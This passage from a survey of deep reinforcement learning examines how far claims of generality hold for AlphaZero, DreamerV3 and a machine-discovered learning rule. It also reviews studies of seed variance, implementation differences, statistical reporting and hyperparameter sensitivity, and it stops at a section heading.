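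A natural reply to Marcus is that AlphaZero had little built-in knowledge compared with earlier programs. Silver and colleagues had already listed it: the grid-shaped inputs and outputs, the rules as used in the search and the encodings, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum game length based on typical games. Stockfish, the chess program they tested it against, had handcrafted measures of king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, rules for which lines to search more deeply, a book of openings and a table of solved endgames. AlphaZero used none of these. It won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

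This reply counts against the suggestion that human chess knowledge explains AlphaZero's strength, but it does not show that the method works on other kinds of task. The rules of a board game contain little knowledge, but they give the search a perfect simulator, so AlphaZero can compute exactly what position follows from any move. A robot or a trading program has no perfect simulator. Marcus concluded that the same machinery might well suffice for other two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, but might fail even on some other games.

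DeepMind later answered part of the objection with MuZero, which learns the model it plans with, and applied it to both Atari and board games. But *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint on DreamerV3, reports that MuZero scored 799 points in Breakout and 0 in Freeway, where the human tester scored 30.

### DreamerV3: one configuration for more than 150 tasks

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, claims that the algorithm outperforms specialized methods on more than 150 tasks "with a single configuration". DreamerV3 learns a world model that predicts the results of the agent's actions, then trains the agent on sequences that the model generates. The developers trained a new agent for each task.

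A single configuration is difficult because tasks differ so much in scale. A point in Pong is worth 1, while scores in other Atari games run into the hundreds of thousands. DQN's developers handled this by clipping rewards. Hafner and colleagues instead compress large numbers with a function they call symlog:

$$\text{symlog}(x)=\text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

Replacing a positive reward r with ln(1 + r) turns 1 into 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. The network can then learn from all three without enormous adjustments to its weights. Larger rewards still count for more, whereas clipping makes all rewards above its limit equal.

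Another technique controls how much the agent explores. The right balance between earning reward and trying varied actions normally depends on the size of the rewards, so DreamerV3 rescales returns. A return is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. DreamerV3 estimates the range $S$ between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides returns by $\max(1,S)$. This scales large returns down to a standard size but leaves small ones unchanged, so that the agent does not mistake noise for reward when rewards are rare.

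DreamerV3's developers also removed a setting that controlled how strongly earlier world models simplified their internal descriptions of images. Users had to set it high for detailed 3D scenes and low for games in which a single pixel can matter. DreamerV3 simplifies weakly everywhere and stops once the descriptions are predictable enough.

Hafner and colleagues tested the techniques by removing them one at a time on 14 tasks. Every technique helped on average, but each was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others. The world model's training objective contributed most, followed by the scaling of returns. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), a study by other researchers, gives a similar list of the design choices that keep DreamerV3's training stable.

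These results support the claim that DreamerV3 needs less per-environment tuning than its predecessors. They also show that people replaced that tuning with design work, studying how the benchmarks differed and creating techniques to handle the differences. Hafner and colleagues mention several other ways of controlling exploration for which they "did not find stable hyperparameters across domains", so they had evidently tried alternatives on a range of tasks. They do not say how many designs they tried or which tasks they used to choose the shared hyperparameters. A task that differs from the benchmarks in a new way might need another technique.

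Some settings also continued to vary. The preprint lists them by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model size (parameters) | Replay ratio | Action repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 1 | 200 million | 32 | 1 |
| DMLab (3D worlds) | 30 | 200 million | 32 | 4 |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 200 million | 64 | 1 |
| Atari | 57 | 200 million | 32 | 4 |
| Atari100k (two hours of play) | 26 | 200 million | 128 | 4 |
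| BSuite (small diagnostic tasks) | 23 | 200 million | 1,024 | 1 |
| Robot control from body sensors | 18 | 12 million | 512 | 2 |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 12 million | 512 | 2 |

The replay ratio, also called the training ratio, is the number of stored time steps the agent trains on for each new one it collects. DreamerV3 trains on batches of 1,024 time steps, so with the settings in the table it updates once per simulator step in BSuite and once every 128 simulator steps in Atari.

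The developers treat model size and replay ratio as ways to spend computing power, not as settings that need tuning. In their experiments on Crafter, a survival game, and one DMLab task, larger models and higher ratios improved performance predictably. They also report that the small model did as well as the large one on robot control. If these results hold generally, a user can choose the largest values the budget allows, and the variation in the table only slightly weakens the claim of generality. However, two tasks are rather weak evidence that larger values improve performance predictably in general.

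In the journal version, Hafner and colleagues say that they used action repeat only where the literature prescribed it. They therefore did not tune it, but they relied on choices that other people had made for those benchmarks, and no one has made those choices yet for a new task.

Most of DreamerV3's comparisons with other algorithms were demanding. Hafner and colleagues compared it with expert algorithms that other people had tuned for each benchmark, which gave those algorithms an advantage. They also tuned PPO, a standard RL algorithm, to find one good configuration for all the benchmarks. When they ran a competitor, TD-MPC2, they found that its code processed images in two ways that were crucial to its performance but that its paper did not mention.

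Minecraft is the paper's closest thing to a held-out test. The developers used their default hyperparameters because extensive tuning would have taken too long. All ten of their agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations, while none of the agents trained with three other algorithms did.

However, people had put a lot of work into the environment. The agent received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond and could craft items with single actions. The developers sped up the breaking of blocks, because an agent that picks actions partly at random would rarely hold a button down for hundreds of steps. They also kept the jump key pressed long enough for a jump to work, and removed a rule that ended some episodes before the agent could pick up its diamond. The other algorithms had the same advantages, so these changes do not explain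 why DreamerV3 did better, but they make the result weaker evidence that it would work "out of the box" in an environment that no one has prepared.

The result also depends on the measure used. Every agent found a diamond at least once, but at the end of training the agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a modified version proposed by other researchers, cites this inconsistency as a sign of weakness on long tasks and suggests that limited memory may be the cause. That interpretation is based on the published result rather than a rerun.

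Reports from outside users suggest that DreamerV3 needs less tuning but still needs some. The drone researchers discussed earlier settled on one configuration for four environments, but only after trying several. In *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025), researchers used the algorithm to control simulated traffic lights and tuned its model size and training ratio, the two settings that its developers also varied. One combination worked in both of their traffic scenarios. They found no evidence that a higher training ratio made learning faster, so the predictable benefit in the original experiments may not extend to every task. Neither group repeated the original benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the published scores hold up.

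### A learning rule that a machine discovered

In DQN, AlphaZero and DreamerV3, people wrote the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the network. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule discovered by computer. The paper suggests that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms as data and computing power grow.

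Their method has an inner loop, in which agents learn to play, and an outer loop, which improves the way they learn:

1. Many agents play in many environments. Each agent's network outputs a policy (its probabilities for choosing each action) and a set of predictions.
2. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a stretch of an agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for the policy and predictions.
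3. The agent adjusts its own network towards those targets.
4. The outer loop checks how much reward the updated agents earn, and adjusts the meta-network so that its targets lead to more.

After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. The frozen meta-network is the learning rule, and the generality claim is that it works in environments not used to discover it.

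People still made many of the choices, including what kinds of output an agent would have. The researchers gave some of the predictions a familiar meaning, such as the value of an action, though most began with none. They also kept raw screen images out of the meta-network, which makes the rule easier to reuse in environments with different inputs. A user of the finished rule still has to choose the agent's network and learning rate. Within these limits, the search found new predictions, and Oh and colleagues report that these identify upcoming events such as large rewards.

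The researchers discovered their first rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games, and it outperformed all existing rules on those games. That result alone would be weak evidence of generality, because the outer loop had optimized the rule for Atari. Whiteson and colleagues would worry about environment overfitting here.

The tests on other benchmarks are therefore more important. Disco57 outperformed published methods on the 16 ProcGen games, did well in Crafter, and ranked third on the leaderboard of a competition in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. None of these environments were in the discovery set. Oh and colleagues also say they tuned the settings of the discovery process only on Atari. The rule kept its advantage on the other benchmarks, which suggests that the advantage did not come only from fitting Atari.

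The researchers then changed the discovery set, which makes this the only one of the four cases where we can see the effect of the developers' choice of environments:

| Discovery set | Result |
|---|---|
| 57 simple grid worlds | Much worse on Atari than Disco57 |
| 57 Atari games (Disco57) | Best on Atari at the time, and strong on unseen benchmarks |
| Atari, ProcGen and 30 DMLab tasks (Disco103) | Similar on Atari, and better than Disco57 on the other benchmarks |

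The grid-world result shows that the discovery method does not produce a strong general rule from just any set of environments. The first two rows use the same number of environments, so the difference comes from what those environments contain. Rules discovered on more Atari games also did better on ProcGen.

ProcGen and DMLab were added to Disco103's discovery set, so its improved scores on them could reflect a closer fit to those benchmarks. Its gains in Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban are better evidence of generality because all three remained outside the set.

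The researchers held those benchmarks out when discovering the rule, but the benchmarks are well known, and researchers who design a discovery method know roughly what sort of task it will face. In Chollet's terms, the tests measure system-centric generalization more than developer-aware generalization. The paper also doesn't report how many discovery methods the researchers tried before this one. Still, they published the Disco103 rule, so anyone can test it on an environment that its developers never considered.

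### From a list of choices to their effects

These accounts show that all four claims depended on choices made by hand, and they identify many of those choices. They can't show how common such choices are in RL as a whole, because all four systems come from one company and are famous because they succeeded. Their papers are probably longer and more thorough than most, and developers would have had less reason to publish an agent that worked only on the games used to tune it.

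A list of design choices also isn't enough to determine how much each one contributed. We know that DQN's developers ended training episodes when the agent lost a life, but not how many of its 29 successes depended on this. Developers do remove parts of their systems to measure the effect, as with DQN's replay and DreamerV3's robustness techniques, but mostly the parts they want credit for. They have less reason to test a convenient episode boundary or a prepared version of Minecraft. Measuring the effect of such a choice requires changing only that choice and training enough agents to distinguish its effect from random variation between seeds.

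## Repeated runs: reproducibility failures in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers can measure how much a result depends on the random seed or the code by retraining the same algorithm and changing only that factor. In deep RL, these repeated runs have sometimes changed which of two algorithms looked better.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied four algorithms that learn to control simulated bodies. They worked mainly with HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg and falls over easily. They changed one factor at a time and trained five agents with different random seeds for each condition.

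### Ten runs of the same algorithm

In their best-known experiment, Henderson et al. (2018) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. The agents had the same hyperparameters and differed only in their random seeds. They divided the agents at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were far apart, and a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A reader shown the unlabelled curves would probably have concluded that they came from two algorithms, one clearly better than the other.

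We should not take that p-value literally. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so a valid test would give a value this low in only about one random split in 600. Either the split was extremely unusual or, more likely, the test was a poor fit for learning curves. The experiment shows that two five-run averages can differ greatly by chance, but a single split isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

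Five runs was normal at the time. The papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed mostly used between three and nine, and a few reported only their best two, three or five runs, which overstates average performance.

Noise varied a lot between tasks. For TRPO on Hopper, the 95% confidence interval for the average score ran from 2,854 to 3,076, and five runs were enough for a useful comparison. For PPO (proximal policy optimization), a successor to TRPO, the interval on HalfCheetah ran from 1,920 to 4,165.

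### One algorithm, several programs

Henderson and colleagues also compared three programs for TRPO and three for DDPG, another algorithm for controlling simulated bodies. These are some of the average scores after two million steps of training:

| Algorithm and code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
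| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

The OpenAI version of TRPO was the best of the three on Hopper and the worst on HalfCheetah. Its gap from the original code on HalfCheetah is about six standard errors, so luck with seeds is an unlikely explanation. A researcher who wanted to beat TRPO there could have lowered the target by almost 90% by choosing the OpenAI version. Some of the implementations differed substantially in method. The rllab version, for example, predicted future reward with a linear model because it did not offer a neural network for this.

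Eight years later, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found that the problem persisted. They trained agents with five popular PPO libraries on 56 Atari games, using the same hyperparameters and five runs per game. Agents beat the human tester's score in half of the runs with three of the libraries, but in less than 15% with the other two, RLlib and Tianshou.

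Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading code example in their repository. The algorithm may have been fine, but a user who followed the example would still have trained a weak agent. Hundal and colleagues did not find the cause of RLlib's results.

The three better libraries performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. One cause was that OpenAI Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two. Its agents averaged 2.1 million points in Atlantis, but when Hundal and colleagues gave every library the same limit on episode length, the average fell to 850,000, in line with the other libraries. This removed the significant differences in three of the nine games. In Chopper Command, though, Baselines still scored about 900 points, while the others scored 5,500 to 6,100.

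Running an experiment with different code can also change the advice researchers draw from it. Hundal and colleagues used another library to repeat three tests from a 2017 study of DDPG settings on HalfCheetah. The best batch size stayed the same, but the largest network no longer beat a smaller one, and leaving rewards unscaled no longer beat scaling them. They describe the original results as specific to the code, but do not call them incorrect. They also identified 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable.

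### How much of PPO's lead came from code details

These comparisons show that code affects results, but not which lines are responsible. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined which parts of the code account for PPO's advantage over TRPO.

PPO's best-known feature is clipping. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

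$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, PPO's objective stops increasing once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as it was before the current round of updates. Many researchers attributed PPO's success to this clipping.

Engstrom and colleagues found nine other details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper mentioned only briefly or not at all. They had enough computing power to test every combination of only four: clipping the network's predictions of future reward, rescaling rewards, a special way of setting the network's initial weights, and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained five agents for each of the 16 combinations at each of several learning rates. The last three had significant effects, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores.

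The researchers then ran PPO and TRPO with and without the code details, averaging at least 80 agents for each score:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the details and TRPO without them. PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d (a two-legged walker), 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO keeps 21% of its lead on Hopper and 40% on Humanoid, but falls slightly behind on Walker2d. When both have them, PPO keeps 48% of its lead on Walker2d and 10% on Hopper, but TRPO wins on Humanoid by about 220 points.

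In each of the six comparisons, less than half of PPO's lead remained, but no single figure captures how much the implementation details contributed, because their effect depends on the algorithm. On Humanoid, they added 132 points to PPO and 444 to TRPO. The comparison in which both algorithms have the details somewhat favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but used the standard ones for PPO.

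They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for code details that worked well without it. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat the version with clipping and no code details on all three tasks, and roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid.

Most of these details can be added to other algorithms of the same type, so they may be at least as general as the clipping. The mistake was giving clipping most of the credit. Anyone who downloads the standard code still benefits from the details, but writing PPO from its main equations may produce a noticeably weaker algorithm.

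### Atari claims after 100 runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how much published rankings depend on the small number of runs behind them. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. Most papers had reported results from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained 100 agents per game for each of five algorithms, then drew smaller sets of these runs to see how much the overall score would have varied.

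The standard summary was the median of the games' average scores. It varied so much that a reliable comparison needed about 50 to 100 runs. The algorithm DER had a lower published score than the algorithm OTR, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

DER had also appeared to lose to CURL, but CURL's reported score was the highest of ten evaluations during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result.

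They found similar problems when they reanalysed other benchmarks. On the full Atari benchmark, the confidence intervals of C51 and an improved version of DQN overlapped considerably, although researchers regarded C51 as much better. On ProcGen, they estimated how often a run of a new algorithm would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, the estimate was only 50–70%, where 50% means no advantage. A small but real advantage can also produce a figure such as 60%, so this is not the probability that the new algorithm is better on average.

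Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval with every overall score. To compute one, a researcher draws runs at random from each game's results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval.

They also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores from all runs and games after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. Suppose eight runs have human-normalized scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2 and 50. Their mean is 6.8, almost entirely because of the last run. The interquartile mean is the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, which is 0.5. Two algorithms did score above 50 in the game James Bond. The median is also robust to such outliers, but it leaves out most of the information in the other scores, and detecting the same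 improvement with it takes far more runs.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. If two algorithms' scores are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their true averages differ by $\delta$, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold requires about

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

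runs of each. With a standard deviation of 7% of the average score, a 10% difference takes about eight runs per algorithm, and a 5% difference takes about 31.

Real scores, however, are often far from normally distributed. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car. The average score was about −425, but the most common result was about −450 and a smaller group of agents scored around −250, so the average described few of the agents.

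Rare failures are a worse problem. In another simple task, Puddle World, about 5% of DQN agents did very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of including none of these failures, in which case the researcher will overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. Patterson and colleagues found that they needed about 30 runs for an accurate average.

Patterson and colleagues also warn that an interquartile mean can hide this failure. In Lunar Lander, a few DQN agents flew away, and dropping the lowest quarter of runs would remove them from the results. They therefore think the interquartile mean is most useful across many environments, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible. For a single environment, they suggest a tolerance interval, which estimates the range containing, say, 90% of individual agents. A confidence interval for the average shrinks towards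 zero width as researchers add runs, but a tolerance interval does not, because the agents continue to differ.

Patterson and colleagues suggest that much of the poor practice in RL could come from researchers mistakenly applying methods common in other fields. They also distinguish demonstrations from scientific studies, and warn that confusing the two can do harm. One successful agent may be enough to demonstrate that a system can do something, but showing that one algorithm is better than another requires a fair comparison and enough runs to support the claim.

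In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) doubt that researchers can usually do enough runs to compare algorithms reliably. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments and used the results to simulate experiments of different sizes. They concluded that researchers need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment to trust the confidence intervals, and sometimes thousands to tell similar algorithms apart.

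Agarwal and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that about ten runs per game gave reliable intervals on Atari 100k. The two groups probably disagree partly because Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once and used the mean, which rare failures can strongly affect. Jordan and colleagues also found that comparing algorithms with very different performance required fewer seeds.

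### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have adopted the newer statistics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a study of modified Atari games, reports interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals and explains why ordinary averages can mislead. Hundal and colleagues also used the intervals that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. But Jordan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few researchers had adopted the more rigorous methods, which require more computation.

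Faster simulators may make it easier to run more seeds. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark for safe robot control on which agents train up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. They found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten for most experiments. Even with ten, no algorithm was best on every task.

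Software can now also make a run exactly repeatable. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated 100 runs with the same seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because calculations on graphics chips can vary slightly. *GzDRL* (2026) describes robot-training software without this problem. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks on a hovering task. With five different seeds, the average score was 18.1 and the standard deviation was 1.3, about 7% of the average. Exact repeatability helps researchers find bugs, but it doesn't show how the algorithm would do with another seed.

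### What a failed repeat implies about generality

If repeating an experiment changes the ranking of two algorithms, the claim that one is better becomes weaker, but both may still be general. The overlap between C51's and DQN's results casts doubt on C51's lead, but both can learn dozens of Atari games. A statistically insignificant difference also does not prove that two algorithms are equal. Agarwal and colleagues could not confirm with 5 to 15 runs that an algorithm called SPR was better than DER, but more runs confirmed it.

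Seed noise also matters less when the effect is very large. All ten DreamerV3 agents found a diamond in Minecraft and none of the rival algorithms' agents did, so a few lucky seeds are not a plausible explanation of the difference.

However, unreliable training does count against a single-configuration claim. If 5% of an algorithm's runs fail in each environment, someone who trains one agent in each of 20 environments has a 64% chance of at least one failure, even though the algorithm's average scores may look excellent. The claim also narrows if results differ greatly between libraries, because the evidence then supports a particular program and not everything called PPO.

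A claim about one trained network depends less on training seeds, because the network already exists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, defends using a single seed to measure a technique that speeds up a model's output. The result was averaged over many prompts and varied little with the randomness of the output, so the likely error was at most about two percentage points. The guide does not accept a single seed as evidence that a change to training improved a model.

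Even a perfect repeat on the same environments leaves most of the generality question unanswered. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a second set of confidence intervals for Atari scores by resampling games as well as runs, to estimate how the scores might change with a different selection of games. These intervals were much wider than those that reflected only differences between runs.

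## Tuning experiments: how far results depend on hyperparameters

Rerunning an algorithm with new seeds does not change its hyperparameters, so it cannot show how much of the score came from choosing them well. To measure that, researchers tune the algorithm separately in each environment, then find the one configuration that does best across all of them, and compare the two scores. A small gap supports the claim that one configuration works across those environments, while a large gap means the algorithm needs separate tuning for each.

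### Measuring the gap

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into a number. They could not average raw scores, because a good score on HalfCheetah is in the thousands and a good score on Swimmer, another simulated body, is around 40. They therefore normalize the score of each configuration $h$ in each environment $e$:

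$$\Gamma(e,h)=\frac{\hat p(e,h)-p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e)-p_5(e)}$$

Here $\hat p(e,h)$ is the average reward per episode over the whole of training. $p_5(e)$ and $p_{95}(e)$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores observed in that environment, so 0 is a poor result and 1 is a very good one. For a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, the algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h).$$

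The first term gives every environment its own best configuration, and the second makes them all share one.

Suppose a developer tries two learning rates and two levels of exploration in Pong and Breakout, and gets these normalized scores:

| Learning rate | Exploration | Pong | Breakout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Low | High | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| High | Low | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
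| High | High | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the developer tunes for each game separately, they can report 1.00 in Pong and 0.90 in Breakout, an average of 0.95. The best shared configuration, a low learning rate with high exploration, averages 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.20, and the shared configuration achieves 79% of the separately tuned score.

Adkins and colleagues also measure effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the number of hyperparameters that need a separate value in each environment. They hold the rest at the best shared values and find the smallest number that must vary for the average score to reach 95% of the separately tuned score. In the example, the separately tuned score is 0.95, so the threshold is about 0.90. If the developer keeps exploration high and chooses only the learning rate for each game, the scores are 0.95 and 0.90. Their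 average of 0.925 is above the threshold, so only one hyperparameter needs a separate value for each game.

This count can be much smaller than the number of hyperparameters an algorithm has. Adkins and colleagues count 16 in DQN and 41 in DreamerV3, excluding those that define the network. Yet DreamerV3's developers claim that one configuration works across a much wider range of tasks than DQN's did. A user needs to know how many of the 41 they would have to change.

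### Improvements that depend on tuning

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants of it. Each variant normalizes some quantity, such as the agent's observations or its estimates of future reward. Researchers had hoped that normalization would make PPO easier to tune, since the scale of rewards and observations varies between environments.

The experiment varied four PPO hyperparameters: the learning rates of its two networks, the strength of its incentive to explore, and a setting that controls how much it relies on actual rewards when estimating future ones. Testing five values of each gave 625 configurations. The researchers trained agents on five simulated bodies, with 200 runs for every configuration, and the full experiment included more than 4.3 million runs.

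None of the six variants both raised the separately tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Three of them rescaled the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than expected, and all three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity.

For two of these, both taken from the work on DreamerV3, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score did. The score of the best shared configuration equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it must have fallen. A user who tunes PPO for each body would gain from adding either technique, while one who wants a single configuration would do better without it. The third variant, which is common in PPO code, raised the tuned score by more than the sensitivity and so helped both users. A paper that reported only separately tuned scores would have presented all three as improvements.

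This result shows that a technique that reduces the need for tuning in one algorithm can increase it in another. It does not refute DreamerV3's claim, because Adkins and colleagues added the techniques to PPO one at a time, whereas DreamerV3 combines them with a world model. DreamerV3's developers also found in their own tests that scaling returns helped.

Adkins and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find significant sensitivity to hyperparameters across the five tasks, which all involved simulated bodies learning to move and so might have been expected to share good settings. For each body, they list what appears to be the best configuration of plain PPO, and the exploration incentive for Walker2d is 100 times as strong as the one for Hopper.

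A sensitivity score applies only to the environments and hyperparameter values tested. A developer could lower it by adding easy environments where every configuration does well, although normalization partly prevents this. When Adkins and colleagues left out each of the five bodies in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO.

### One configuration for six small environments

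Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making the shared configuration the standard way to compare algorithms. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run every configuration in every environment a few times, for example three.
2. Normalize each score by converting it to the fraction of all runs in that environment that did worse.
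3. Choose the configuration with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that configuration many more times in each environment, and report only the new runs.

The fourth step removes the winner's curse from the reported score, and it is affordable because only one configuration is left.

To check the procedure against something close to the true answer, Patterson and colleagues ran every configuration of four algorithms 250 times in each of six small environments, including Acrobot, Mountain Car, Puddle World and Lunar Lander. Two of the algorithms were DQN and DeepQ, a version of DQN with a different loss function. The other two used simpler, hand-designed features instead of neural networks.

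No single learning rate let DQN solve most of the six environments. The learning rates that worked in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, hardly overlapped with those that worked in Puddle World. In the popular trio of Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, DQN seemed to need little tuning. If the researchers had tested only those three, they could have reported that one learning rate was enough.

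DeepQ looked reliable in all six environments when the researchers tuned it separately for each one. The shared configuration with the best average score did well in four environments but worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The average hides those two failures. Castro argues against aggregate scores partly because sensitivity to hyperparameters differs so much between environments.

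In some cases, switching from separate to shared tuning lowered an algorithm's score by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the four algorithms kept the same order. In this experiment, separate tuning exaggerated how widely each algorithm worked.

The best learning rate also depended on how performance was judged. For DQN in Cartpole, $2^{-9}$ gave the highest average, $2^{-10}$ gave the best results in lucky runs, and $2^{-7}$, which is four times $2^{-9}$, was the safest against very bad runs. A developer who chooses by the average may therefore publish a setting that a cautious user would reject.

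Shared tuning was statistically easier because it requires one hyperparameter choice instead of six. Patterson and colleagues drew small samples from their 250 runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With separate tuning and three runs per configuration, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly in Acrobot and 54% did in Cliff World. With shared tuning, the same three runs per configuration, and then 250 runs of the winning configuration, every simulated paper got the overall ranking right. The two results are not quite comparable, because an overall ranking is easier to get right than a ranking in one environment. Shared tuning was also less consistent about individual environments.

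The researchers then used the procedure to settle a disagreement about DDPG, which explores by adding random noise to its actions. Its developers used noise that drifts smoothly over time, but others later switched to independent noise at each step. The researchers tested each version with a single configuration across 28 control tasks and found no meaningful difference between the two.

### Moving settings to a new task

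In these two studies, the researchers chose the shared configuration after seeing results from every environment it had to work in. Generality claims also cover environments that nobody has tried, where that configuration should do worse.

Patterson and colleagues chose each algorithm's configuration on two of the six environments, picked at random, and scored it on all six. The rankings became very unstable, even with 100 runs per configuration. With three runs, only about 40% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms correctly, and DQN's score in Lunar Lander could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98.

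DQN's Atari result seems to conflict with this, since its developers tuned it on five games and it did well in many of the other 44. The tuning most likely carried over because Atari games have a lot in common. They share a screen format and a joystick, and DQN's developers clipped all the rewards to the same range. The six small environments have different kinds of observation and very different rewards. The Atari claim was also easier to satisfy. A mediocre configuration can still reach 75% of a tester's score, but it can change how similar algorithms rank.

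Even a small change in the task can require new settings. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a simulated car that learned to park with PPO. The settings tuned for perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking, but they failed for parallel parking, even after the researchers adjusted the reward to suit it. To get similar results, the researchers had to change the learning rate, store more experience, train on larger batches and train for longer. Testing only the first two manoeuvres would not have revealed the need for these changes.

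Good settings may also depend on what the agent can observe. Eimer, Benjamins and Lindauer (2022), in *Hyperparameters in Contextual RL are Highly Situational*, varied a physical property of a task, such as gravity for a pendulum or the length of one link of Acrobot's arm. The agent could see the current value in one version but not in the other. An automatic tuner chose different settings for the two versions, although the physics was the same. Seeing the value improved the best results, from −185 to −80 in Acrobot, but it also seemed to make good settings harder to find, because most seeds failed with the settings the tuner chose.

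In Lunar Lander, the tuner found no settings that worked when the agent could see the strength of gravity. Eimer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that each strength of gravity needs its own settings. They call their findings preliminary because they ran the tuner only once per case, on a single seed. Tuning is noisy, so some of the differences between the chosen settings could be due to chance.

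Some tasks are much more sensitive to hyperparameters than others. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) compared four tasks in two physics simulators. HalfCheetah was the most sensitive, while balancing an inverted pendulum worked across most of the hyperparameter range. If a method transfers without tuning between several tasks like the pendulum, that is weak evidence that it is general.

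### Evidence from 160,000 training runs

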